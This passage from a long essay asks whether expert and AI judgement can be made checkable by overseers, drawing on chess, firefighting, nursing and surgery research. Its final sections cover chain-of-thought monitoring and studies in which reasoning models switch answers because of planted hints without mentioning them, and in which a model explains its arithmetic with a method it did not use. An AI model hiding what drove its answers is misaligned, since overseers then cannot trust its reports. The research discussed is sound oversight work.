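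The computer program CHREST implements much of this theory. It moves a simulated eye over the board, takes in at most 25 squares at a time, and sorts what it finds through a network of tests until it reaches a stored chunk. It learned its chunks by scanning positions from master games. Its simulated eye rests on each spot for 272 milliseconds on average, compared with 260 for human masters. A related program, CHUMP, links the chunks to moves. When the chunks suggest different moves, CHUMP weighs how many favour each move and how often that move has occurred with them. CHUMP plays by recognition alone and plays weakly, though it is better at judging positions than at tactics.

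Because the programs play weakly, they don't establish that grandmasters work this way. They do show that a skill can consist of explicit steps without containing any maxim a player could recite. Chunks get more direct support from the finding that masters remember slightly more than weaker players even when the pieces are placed at random. The theory explains this by small familiar groups turning up by chance. It is hard to see how a grasp of the whole position would help when the arrangement makes no sense as a whole.

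The Dreyfus brothers might answer that linking a pattern to a move is not what they mean by following a rule. Much of the disagreement would then be about words, and the answer wouldn't support premise 2. Feigenbaum complained that when he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would agree, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks would know it wasn't true. "At this point," he wrote, "knowledge threatens to become ten thousand special cases." The brothers reply that telling apart thousands of special cases is what an expert does. But special cases can still be listed, and at a minute each, someone could go through 100,000 of them in about a working year. This is a fairly mild case of the length limit.

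Their stronger reply is that many of the cases have no names or precise definitions. An entry in the list might have to be a recording of an engine, because no sentence could describe the sound well enough. An overseer could still listen to the recording if she has learned to hear the difference, and to check one decision she would need only the entries that bear on it. But what she learned might disappoint her. "In positions like these, masters usually moved the knight here" could be a faithful explanation of CHUMP's choice, and it is much like the answer the hospital director got when she asked about March.

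### Whether experts think while they perform

The Dreyfus brothers write that the expert normally doesn't solve problems and "does not even think". They say she may reflect if she has time, but she does this by examining how the situation strikes her, perhaps trying to see it another way, rather than by going back to calculating.

The philosopher John McDowell disputed part of this in a 2007 exchange with Hubert Dreyfus in the journal *Inquiry*. He agreed that skilled people often act without reflecting, but denied that they act without concepts. Someone who catches a frisbee doesn't deliberate, but she has a concept of what she is doing and can say that she is catching it. Dreyfus brought up Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who fielded hard balls well but threw wildly when he had time to think. McDowell could accept this example, since it shows that attention can spoil a movement but not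 whether the player was using concepts before. McDowell may well be right, but his point is of little help to an overseer, because a person who can say what she is doing may not be able to say why it was the right thing to do.

Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, rejects more of Hubert Dreyfus's account. In *Thought in Action* (2016), she argues that experts often think about what they are doing while they do it, and that this often improves their performance. She and C. D. A. Evans had argued in 2011 that even a chess player's intuitive moves are rational, because the player can justify them. Gobet replied in *Concepts without intuition lose the game* that both this view and Dreyfus's are too extreme, because chess skill depends on combining intuition with deliberate search.

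Chess is a good place to test these claims because researchers can vary how long a player has to think. In an informal test by the Dreyfus brothers, Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Gobet and Chassy object that the brothers don't say how much weaker the opponent was or how Kaplan played without the distraction. In controlled experiments with many more players, Robbins and colleagues (1995) found that this kind of distraction made players' moves substantially worse.

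*Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies that suggest different answers to whether strong players choose better moves when they have longer to think. Calderwood and colleagues (1988) compared games played at about five seconds a move and at about two minutes a move. The masters' moves were about as good in the fast games, while those of weaker club players got worse. Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave players up to five minutes on a position and compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. In complex positions, players at every level tended to improve on their first idea. The quality of the first move accounted for 7.8 per cent of the variation in the players' skill, and the quality of the final move for 15.2 per cent. The stronger players therefore stood out more after thinking, although both figures are low.

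Chassy and colleagues then tested intuition by showing 56 chess positions for five seconds each to 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world. The players rated each position on a seven-point scale, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black, and the researchers compared these ratings with a chess program's. Skill accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in error, so stronger players do see more at a glance. But even the world-class players were off by 1.17 points on average, and the candidate masters were off by 1.58. Someone who answered "equal" every time would have been off by about 1.71, because the positions were spread evenly over the seven ratings.

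The players also made larger errors on crowded boards than on emptier ones. Chassy and colleagues count this against the brothers, because extra pieces should not slow down someone who takes in the whole position at once. That conclusion seems hasty, since a person who recognises whole positions might also do worse on crowded boards because each resembles fewer boards she has seen before.

In a reply to Gobet, Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) repeat Stuart Dreyfus's 1982 argument that calculation can't be crucial to strong chess masters, because they still play at expert level with ten seconds a move. Masters clearly rely heavily on recognition. But Gobet and Chassy cite studies in which even grandmasters played worse with less time, though still very well. An overseer considering a plan for next year has no reason to settle for a judgment made in ten seconds.

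A chess player who calculates can also use her calculations to justify a move. If she gives up a rook, she can play out the moves that follow and show that every defence loses. This justification isn't a rule she learned as a beginner, and another player can check it on a board. The brothers' account of what happens when someone asks an expert for reasons leaves out this kind of reason. Players can't justify every good move this way, since the benefits of some come too far ahead for anyone to play out.

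### The bottleneck, and the way round it

Feigenbaum's programs were called expert systems. One of them, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory readings, and a similar program, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections. Both did well in their narrow fields. To build such a system, engineers interviewed experts and programmed in their rules. Getting rules from experts was so slow and unreliable that Feigenbaum came to see it as the bottleneck in building these systems. Arthur Samuel had met the same difficulty with a draughts program he began in 1947, using rules from master players. After 35 years it could beat any amateur but did not play at champion level, and Samuel blamed the masters for not knowing enough about their own thinking.

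The economist David Autor named the general difficulty in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He argued that programmers can automate a task only if someone can spell out the procedure, and that people can't do this for many of the tasks they do easily. Computers had therefore replaced clerks and factory workers who followed set routines, but had done much less to replace managers, whose work needs judgement and persuasion, or cleaners, who must adapt to different rooms. This helped explain why employment had grown at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrunk in the middle.

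Engineers got round the bottleneck with machine learning. They gave computers many labelled pictures of cats instead of asking people how they recognise one. In *Polanyi's Revenge*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes how AI moved from tasks that people can explain to tasks that they can do but not explain. He thinks researchers then went too far and made systems learn from data even what people could have told them. He cites a system trained on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, although the puzzle has simple, known rules.

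Kambhampati warns that people have little reason to expect the reasoning of such systems to make sense to them. But a skill learned from examples may still have a short explanation, as the short lead in the TEA laser did, and the same may be true of solving Rubik's Cube. Kambhampati also mentions an approved system for detecting skin cancer that was easily misled by surgical markings beside harmless moles. Nobody had programmed that mistake as a rule, but investigators found it and could describe it in a sentence.

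The brothers have a mixed record. They were right that rules taken from experts would not produce experts, and that researchers would give up trying to build intelligence that way. But Hubert Dreyfus also argued that programs that search through possible moves could not reach expert level in games like chess. Deep Blue, a program of this kind, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1992, Hubert wrote that the neural-network approach, which underlies nearly all of today's AI, was "getting its deserved chance to fail". By 2004, Stuart was more hopeful, at least about programs that learn by trial and error. Both brothers also held that learners get beyond competence only by caring about success and failure as embodied, emotional beings do. That may be true of nurses, whom they cite, but computers have become expert at many things without caring in this way.

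Much of their description of the human expert survives. Experts recognise a great deal at a glance, and the rules they give when asked are often not what produced the judgement. So premise 1 stands. The failed predictions weaken premise 2, because Hubert Dreyfus had inferred limits on what any explicit procedure could do from what experts can't state. Deep Blue did by explicit calculation what grandmasters do largely by intuition. But its calculations were far too long for anyone to follow, so here too the obstacle for an overseer is length.

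### Taste in choosing experiments

Scientists often use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. It seems a good example of what the Dreyfus brothers meant by expertise, since researchers acquire it over years and find it hard to teach. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability in AI research, using eight open-ended problems, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. The AI model being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI system, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised AI chip.

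For comparison, the researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The researchers divided the computing time the best human attempt needed to reach a given score by the time the model needed. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the ratio was 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could do in about 17 hours what took the best expert 40. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert.

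This partly supports premise 3, that superhuman AI competence is of the kind nobody can put into checkable steps. An AI system now outdoes experts at a judgement they struggle to explain. But the details make the judgement look less mysterious. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the AI-designed solutions by novelty. Some followed a known recipe, and others combined or adapted known methods. Neither these nor the human experts' solutions contained a component new to the literature. An overseer could therefore look up every component of a winning solution. But the taste lies in choosing one combination over thousands of others, and she would still not know why the model chose that one.

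The models also did better when they deliberated more. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, used its computing time more efficiently the more it reasoned. In one version, the researchers kept it thinking between experiments, and it often wrote down the score it expected and the results that would make it abandon the experiment. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one at its highest setting, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. The brothers thought that asking people for reasons pushed them back to the level of a beginner. If the same were true of these models, more explicit reasoning should have made them worse. An overseer can also check the written predictions by comparing the expected score with the real one.

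TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on. *TASTE*, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), comes closer by testing whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human researcher. But the benchmark's answers were the researchers' opinions and nobody ran the experiments, so a model with better taste than theirs would also have lost marks where it disagreed with them.

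Even in TasteVal, the models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it could mistake luck for progress. An overseer can deal with this by asking for several more runs before she accepts a result, without needing to know where the idea for the experiment came from.

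## What experts leave out, and what interviewers recover

The Dreyfus brothers relied heavily on what experts say when asked for their rules. An expert who can't state her rules may still be able to say what she noticed about a recent patient. Since the 1980s, psychologists have asked experts about particular cases and compared the reasons people give with what they do. This work tests premise 2, that nobody can state in checkable steps what an expert cannot state.

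### One option at a time

In 1985, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues began studying how fire commanders make decisions when they have very little time. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes their interviews with 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult or unusual incidents, mostly fires. The researchers found 156 points at which an officer could have done something else. Officers compared two or more options at fewer than 12 per cent of these points, though the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices. At 127 of them, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. Many officers didn't think they had made a decision, and the interviewers sometimes had to ask what a foolish novice might have done instead.

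Klein and his colleagues called their account the recognition-primed decision model. A commander notices certain cues and recognises the kind of fire he is facing. Recognising it gives him an idea of what should happen next and a usual course of action. If he has time, he imagines carrying the action out. If it works in his imagination, he gives the order. If he foresees a problem, he changes the plan to avoid it, and if he can't, he drops the plan and considers the next one that comes to mind. When events don't go as he expected, he reconsiders what kind of fire it is.

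One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging face down on the metal supports of a sign at a motorway overpass. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could see that turning her over would endanger her and the two firefighters holding her. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. A second standard device, a strap, had the same drawback, and he couldn't think of a way to adapt it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Less than a minute after he started considering the options, he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind with one buckle.

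The commander may not have known why the harness came to mind first, but any firefighter could have checked his reason for rejecting it by looking at the harness and the woman. He came up with the option through recognition, then imagined using it, which gave him a justification for accepting or rejecting it. An overseer who checked his justification for the belt he used instead might have improved the result. The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it, though a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope tied to her wrists would have been better.

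Other decisions in the study had no stated reasons at the time. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire, with little effect. The house was getting very hot but was strangely quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source of the fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues suggest that he was responding to a mismatch, because a fire that hot should have been noisy and the water should have worked. An instructor could quickly teach a recruit to look for this mismatch, whether or not it prompted the officer's order.

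### The nurses who knew before the blood test

Klein's study helped start a field called naturalistic decision making, which studies experienced people doing their own jobs, often under pressure. Kahneman and Klein write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that one of its aims is to demystify intuition by finding the cues experts use. The field's main tool is cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for drawing out what experts know. In the version Klein's group used, the expert recalls one difficult incident and tells the story without interruption. The interviewer builds a timeline from the story and then goes back over each point, asking what the expert saw and knew rather than relying on questions about why she decided as she did.

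The best-known result comes from a study of neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it (Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, 1993). At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. The researchers then asked them about specific incidents and drew up a list of cues and patterns from their answers. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

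*Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) reproduces one nurse's story. She was supervising a trainee when she happened to walk past a baby whose colour looked wrong. The skin was mottled, the belly was slightly rounded, and the chart showed an unstable temperature. The baby's heel was still bleeding several minutes after being pricked for a blood sample. The trainee said the baby seemed sleepy. She had also noticed the temperature falling and had turned up the incubator's heat. The experienced nurse went straight to the doctor and listed the temperature, the colour, the lethargy and the bleeding heel. He put the baby on antibiotics at once and ordered laboratory cultures.

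The nurse was worried at first glance, before she had looked at the chart, so what she told the doctor was not a complete account of how she had reached her judgement. But he could check most of it himself within a minute, and it was enough to justify antibiotics. No doubt he also trusted her. The trainee had much of the same information but thought the falling temperature meant the baby was getting cold, so she lacked the pattern that connected the signs, which the older nurse could explain to her afterwards.

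Crandall and Gamblian (1991) confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a training programme for new nurses. Kahneman and Klein report that the programme spread widely through the profession, though a count of infections caught early would be stronger evidence. Even so, this case counts strongly against premise 2 as a general claim. The limit on what the nurses could explain was largely practical, and the right questions overcame it, although their silence when first asked had made it look like a limit in principle.

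Klein and colleagues treat the results of these interviews as hypotheses, because memories of an incident can be distorted. They add that turning what people noticed into a list of cues often oversimplifies it. These problems are serious for a psychologist who wants to know what went on in the nurse's head, but they matter less to a doctor, who can check hospital records to see whether babies with unstable temperatures and heels that keep bleeding do turn out to be infected.

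In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed 19 nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that destroys part of a newborn's bowel and kills 20 to 40 per cent of those who get it. She asked each nurse to describe a case the nurse had spotted, one she had missed, and a false alarm. Textbooks often gave a single list of signs, but Militello used the nurses' stories to sort them into early signs in the gut, signs of infection, and late signs in the gut. In her rough account, one or two early signs, such as a swelling belly or hidden blood in the stool, make a nurse watch more closely. If there are two or more, together with signs of infection, she usually notifies a doctor or the nurse in charge. If there is any late sign, such as a hard abdomen, she calls the doctor immediately.

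A hospital director could read those rules and check whether a nurse had followed them. Militello expected experienced nurses to assess babies differently from newer ones, but found little difference. She suggests that her newer nurses, who all had at least two years in nursing, may already have learned the strategies. The interviews may also have missed whatever the best nurses do better. One entry on her list of infection signs, "Look of the baby", gives some support to this second explanation.

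The same gap appears in official guidance a quarter of a century later. NICE's *Risk factors and clinical indicators* (2021), part of the guidance on newborn infection from England's health-guidance body, gives precise thresholds for many signs, such as 60 breaths a minute or a heart rate of 160, but it also lists "Appears ill to a healthcare professional". Nobody has managed to spell out everything behind that judgement, so NICE put the judgement itself on the checklist. An overseer could likewise accept the judgement of an expert she had reason to trust, but she would be relying on that person rather than on a step she could check.

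Monitor readings don't replace that look. In *Clinician observation of physiological trend monitoring to identify late-onset sepsis* (2008), clinicians saw only graphs of babies' vital signs and had to identify the babies who had developed an infection. The median clinician was right about 67 per cent of the recordings. Clinicians recognised 53 per cent of the infected babies and correctly ruled out infection in 80 per cent of the others. Specialist neonatal nurse practitioners did better than other groups, so experience helps even with graphs. But a nurse at the bedside can see much that the graphs leave out.

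### What surgeons forget to teach

Studies of surgery can roughly measure how much experts leave out, which the nurse studies don't do. Researchers list the steps in an operation and count how many a surgeon mentions. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the front of the neck that opens an airway. On average, the surgeons left out 71 per cent of the points of clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained *how* to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time. The surgeons were experienced and were trying to teach, so the omissions were presumably not deliberate.

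The researchers then interviewed the surgeons, who described an average of 44 per cent of the steps without prompting and 66 per cent with the prompts of cognitive task analysis. The remaining third could still be put into words, since every step was on the list because someone had stated it. The researchers had interviewed three more surgeons to make the list, and a colleague may remember steps that one surgeon forgets. The study can't show how much all of them left out, since a step that no surgeon mentioned would not be on the list.

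Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found much the same with an emergency repair to the artery in the thigh. Surgeons describing the procedure from memory omitted nearly 70 per cent of the decisions. A cognitive task analysis interview produced a description about 70 per cent more complete and accurate, but only one surgeon was interviewed this way, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

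Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) tested whether teaching the recovered steps helps trainees. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, they randomly assigned 26 medical students and trainee surgeons to ordinary teaching of the neck operation or to teaching based on interviews with six experts. Surgeons who didn't know which teaching each participant had received then watched them operate on a model. Those taught from the interviews scored 17.75 out of 19 on average, against 15.14 for the others. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test of knowledge.

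The result is encouraging, but the comparison favoured the new course. The researchers drew the 19-point checklist and the teaching materials from the same interviews, so the new course's students had in effect been taught what the checklist measured. Their instructor was also one of the surgeons interviewed. The trial shows that people can learn the recovered steps and carry them out, but it gives less reason to believe that patients would do better.

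### Chicks and clinicians

Philosophers and psychologists have often used chick sexing as an example of a skill that nobody can explain. Hatcheries want to separate female chicks from males on the day they hatch, when the two look almost identical, and professional sexers spend a long time learning to do it. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987) studied the task with the help of a very experienced sexer and found that much of it depends on the shape of one tiny bump, which bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. They put this into a short written instruction. Before reading it, novices sorted photographs of chicks only a little better than chance. Afterwards, they did about as well as professionals on the same photographs.

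A skill that had seemed beyond words turned out to depend largely on knowing where to look. The photographs made the task easier, because a professional has to open up a live, wriggling chick and find the bump in a moment. Reading a page doesn't teach anyone to do that, though it would help a hatchery manager check a sexer's verdict on one chick.

Another way to find out what an expert is doing is to ignore what she says and fit a formula to her judgements. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, Lewis Goldberg (1970) gave 29 clinicians the personality test results of 861 patients and asked which patients were psychotic and which neurotic. Each result consisted of scores on 11 scales. For each clinician, Goldberg then found the weights that best reproduced that clinician's own answers, in a formula of the form

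judgement = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁

Here x₁ to x₁₁ are the patient's scores and w₁ to w₁₁ show how much the clinician seemed to rely on each. Goldberg fitted the weights to what the clinician had said, whether or not it was correct. When he tried the formulas on new cases, they were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

This is possible because people are inconsistent. A clinician who sees the same results on a Monday morning and a Friday afternoon may give two different answers. The formula keeps her general policy and drops the variation. Kahneman and Klein think no other reason is plausible. If they are right, some of what an expert can't explain about her judgements is error, and an overseer loses nothing when an explanation leaves it out.

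The clinician may still have known things that the formula missed. She might have had real insight into a few unusual patients and still have been less accurate than the formula overall, because her slips outweighed her insight. The personality test had also reduced each patient to 11 numbers before the experiment began. A nurse looking at a sick baby has to work out for herself which signs matter, and that seems to be the hardest part to put into words.

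### Reasons that are not the reasons

The experts so far have mostly said too little, but people also give false reasons and believe them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe laying out four identical pairs of stockings and asking passers-by to choose the best. People tended to choose the rightmost pair. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that the position had affected their choice.

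Numbers can influence people in the same unnoticed way. Suppose a researcher asks one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and asks another group the same question about $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein say the two sets of estimates may differ by as much as $35,000, because the higher price makes people think of Mercedes and the lower one makes them think of Volkswagens. People influenced this way confidently deny it.

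Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph she had rejected, and asked why she had chosen it. Participants missed most of these swaps. They readily explained the choice, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

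The woman in the photograph was wearing earrings, so a reason that mentions them would pass a fact-check, even though it could not have produced the choice. Such a reason may justify a single plan, but an overseer can't use it to predict what the expert will choose next time.

Asking for an explanation can also damage the judgement. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a film of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber's face. Those who did were worse at picking him out of a line-up of photographs, an effect the researchers called verbal overshadowing. In 2014, a large group of laboratories jointly replicated the effect. It was much larger when people described the face just before seeing the line-up than straight after the film. This fits Polanyi's view that people recognise faces by something they can't describe, and it gives limited support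 to the Dreyfus brothers' worry about demanding reasons from experts. An overseer can avoid most of the damage by having the expert write down her judgement before anyone asks her to explain it.

In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that psychologists have been too quick to conclude that people don't know why they decide as they do. In many of the studies, they say, researchers asked poor questions. Good questions are about the information that drove the choice, come soon enough that people haven't forgotten it, and are sensitive enough to pick up knowledge held with little confidence. The stockings study may fail on the first point. Perhaps people inspected the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. They would then end up with the one on the right, but position would have affected the choice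 only by setting the order in which they looked, and "it seemed the best quality" would be a fairly honest answer.

The nurses' answers support this criticism, because the nurses could not answer a general question but had a great deal to say about a particular baby. Choice blindness is harder to explain away, because earrings on the face a participant rejected can't be the reason they chose the other one, however good the question. But those participants were choosing quickly between strangers' faces, with little at stake and little to remember, unlike a nurse describing the night a baby nearly died. It seems that experts often know more about their reasons than they first say, and that their sincerity is a poor guide to whether they are right about those reasons.

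Better questions can also mislead, because an expert may make up answers to oblige a persistent interviewer. Klein's team tried to guard against this in the fire study by first pressing the officers for rules and comparisons, which were not the kind of answer the team ended up reporting. Even so, they describe their analysis of the decision points as largely inferential. That is another reason to test a recovered cue against what happened to the patients or the fires before relying on it.

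### When to trust a judgement without reasons

If experts' explanations are often incomplete and sometimes false, people need another way to decide which experts to believe. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, worked for several years with Klein, who had spent his studying people with excellent intuition. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

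Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The surroundings must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are reliable signs of what will happen next. The person must have had a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses and fire commanders meet both conditions for much of their work. Stock pickers do not, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor often predicted correctly which of his patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands.

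Kahneman and Klein hold that an expert's confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, partly because a flimsy but consistent story makes people feel certain. Confidence is sometimes informative, though. The clinicians who looked at graphs of babies' vital signs were right about 82 per cent of the time when they were very confident, compared with 67 per cent overall.

Given the two conditions, the hospital director is right to want an explanation of the system's plan. The system has drawn up rotas for years, and she learned within days whether each one worked. That record is a reason to trust its next rota. Closing a surgical ward and moving operations to the autumn is a different task. She gets only one result a year, and it is mixed up with everything else that happened that year. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals who are skilled at one task often feel equally sure about a related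 task at which they have no skill. So a good record at rotas is a weak reason to approve the plan.

Kahneman and Klein also make a claim that bears on premise 2. For an intuition to be skilled, they write, valid cues "must be specifiable, at least in principle", even if the person using them can't specify them. A child can't say how she tells dogs from cats, but something about dogs makes it possible. This is more an assumption about what skill is than a finding, but it is reasonable, since otherwise people would be responding correctly without any cue to respond to. It doesn't imply that the cues are few, or that anyone has words for them.

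People can often follow a cue that they could not have found themselves. Kahneman and Klein note that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns on the chessboard that other grandmasters missed, but that weaker players could see that the idea was sound once someone led them through it. This is harder when each cue is weak. In a review of 136 studies by Grove and colleagues (2000), mostly in psychology and medicine, statistical methods predicted better than clinicians in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in 8. Kahneman and Klein think statistical methods do better because they pick up weak cues and use them consistently, not because clinicians overlook strong, simple ones, which people usually find with enough practice and feedback.

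If experienced people have already found most of the strong signs in their field, a better predictor may add mainly weak ones. A long list of weak signs is tiring for an overseer to check and gives little feeling of understanding. Experienced people sometimes miss strong signs, though. The builders of the TEA laser had plenty of practice and still didn't notice that the length of one wire mattered.

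### What the best interviews leave behind

Interviewers fail to recover some perceptual knowledge. A commander at a factory fire in Klein's study went up on the roof, found it spongy and ordered his men off. The fire was probably burning underneath them. To an inexperienced firefighter every roof feels spongy, and Klein and colleagues say that nobody can describe the difference between a sound roof and a weakened one. People learn it by walking on both. Recognizing a sick baby by its look seems similar. But chick sexing also seemed impossible to describe until someone found out where to look. An engineer might measure how far a roof gives under a known weight, and that could be most of what the commander felt.

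Interviews also recover only part of how experts deal with exceptions. Militello's nurses could explain away nearly any single sign of bowel disease, depending on the baby, and an experienced nurse searches the chart for an innocent cause before worrying. Militello's rules don't list all the innocent causes, and an interview about one baby brings out only those that applied to that baby. The same problem came up in the fire study, when interviewers asked a commander why he had sent a hose in through the front of a burning house instead of round the back. He explained that water from the back would drive the fire further into the house, then added that the back might be right if the house was empty or not worth saving, or if the fire threatened the building next door. More questions would probably have produced more exceptions. This is a mild form of the length limit, since an interviewer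 can keep asking for as long as there is money and patience.

Finally, interviews can't recover what no expert has noticed. That takes measurement or experiment, such as following a few hundred babies and recording as much as possible about them. None of these gaps shows that a competence can't be expressed in checkable steps, although if experts still can't put something into words after many interviews, that is some evidence that it will be hard to do. In the meantime, a hospital can test a judgement it can't analyse by having two experienced nurses look at the same baby separately, recording what each thinks before the blood test comes back, and counting how often they are right.

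## Whether AI systems can report how they reach their answers

Interviewers got the neonatal nurses to say what had alarmed them about a particular baby, but nobody could check their accounts against what had happened in their brains. Researchers can partly do this with a language model, by asking it how it reached an answer and then tracing what happened in the network. They can therefore use existing systems to test premise 3, the claim that nobody can put superhuman AI competence into checkable steps.

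### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model is a network that turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each word that might come next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the AI company Anthropic. They built a partial substitute for the network out of "features", which are patterns of activity that each tend to appear with something a person can name, such as a number close to 36 or a number ending in 9. For a given question, they graphed which features had strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. They then suppressed features in the real network to see whether its behaviour changed as expected.

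When the model added 36 and 59, it ran two calculations side by side. In the approximate one, features for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other was exact but dealt only with the last digits, and worked like a memorised table. A feature for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Neither calculation gives the answer alone, but together they do, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The approximate sum can be off by almost 5 in either direction and the final answer will still be correct.

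When the researchers then asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the graph contains nothing like it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of adding.

The model's explanation justifies the answer even though it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached it, because anyone can follow the carrying and confirm that the sum is 95. An overseer needs nothing more for arithmetic. But the model could give a sound method only because people had worked one out centuries ago and written it down many times. No textbook explains why a particular hospital should close a ward in March. If a system explains that decision in the same way, by drawing on what people usually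 write about hospital plans, its explanation might be neither faithful nor sound.

The method the model actually used is short enough to describe in a paragraph and try with a pencil. The model could not report it, but outsiders could, much as Biederman and Shiffrar found the bump that chick sexers were looking at. Lindsey and colleagues also saw the last-digit feature at work outside plain sums, for instance when the model had to work out the year in which a volume of a journal appeared, which showed that the feature was a general part of the model's skill.

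The researchers reported that their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's own summary of the research, a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of work. The hospital system's plan draws on years of records, so tracing it would probably take much longer.

### Why visible reasoning seemed to solve the problem

Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the sum in one go and explained it afterwards. Reasoning models, which became common in late 2024, write a long text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If a model first writes "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1", those words become part of its input as it continues, and its answer can depend on them.

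There was good reason to think that the answers to hard problems would have to depend on the written steps. A transformer, the usual design, runs through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces, which limits how many consecutive steps it can take before the next word. To follow a longer chain, it must write down an intermediate result and then use it, as a person does with long multiplication on paper.

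Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* shows how a company could measure this limit, using a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They draw the whole computation as a graph and find the longest path that doesn't pass through anything a person can read, such as a written word. In an ordinary transformer with 100 layers, that path is about 100 layers long, however long the text becomes. A thousand-word calculation may go a thousand times deeper in total, but the model writes a readable word after each pass through its layers.

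If AI systems have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, the reasoning behind their most impressive work will already be in words. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a "unique opportunity for AI safety" but warned that it might be fragile. It would also count against premise 3, because the systems' competence would become more explicit as the problems got harder. But this holds only if the written steps include whatever changed the answer, and if models continue to need them.

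### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers test the written steps by planting a hint. They put a multiple-choice question to a model, then put it again with a cue pointing to one of the options, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model now switches to C, the cue presumably made the difference. The score is

share of hints admitted = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

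*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary model from the same company. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, used a different set of hints and found lower rates of 39 per cent for R1 and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the same study, further training on getting answers right raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one.

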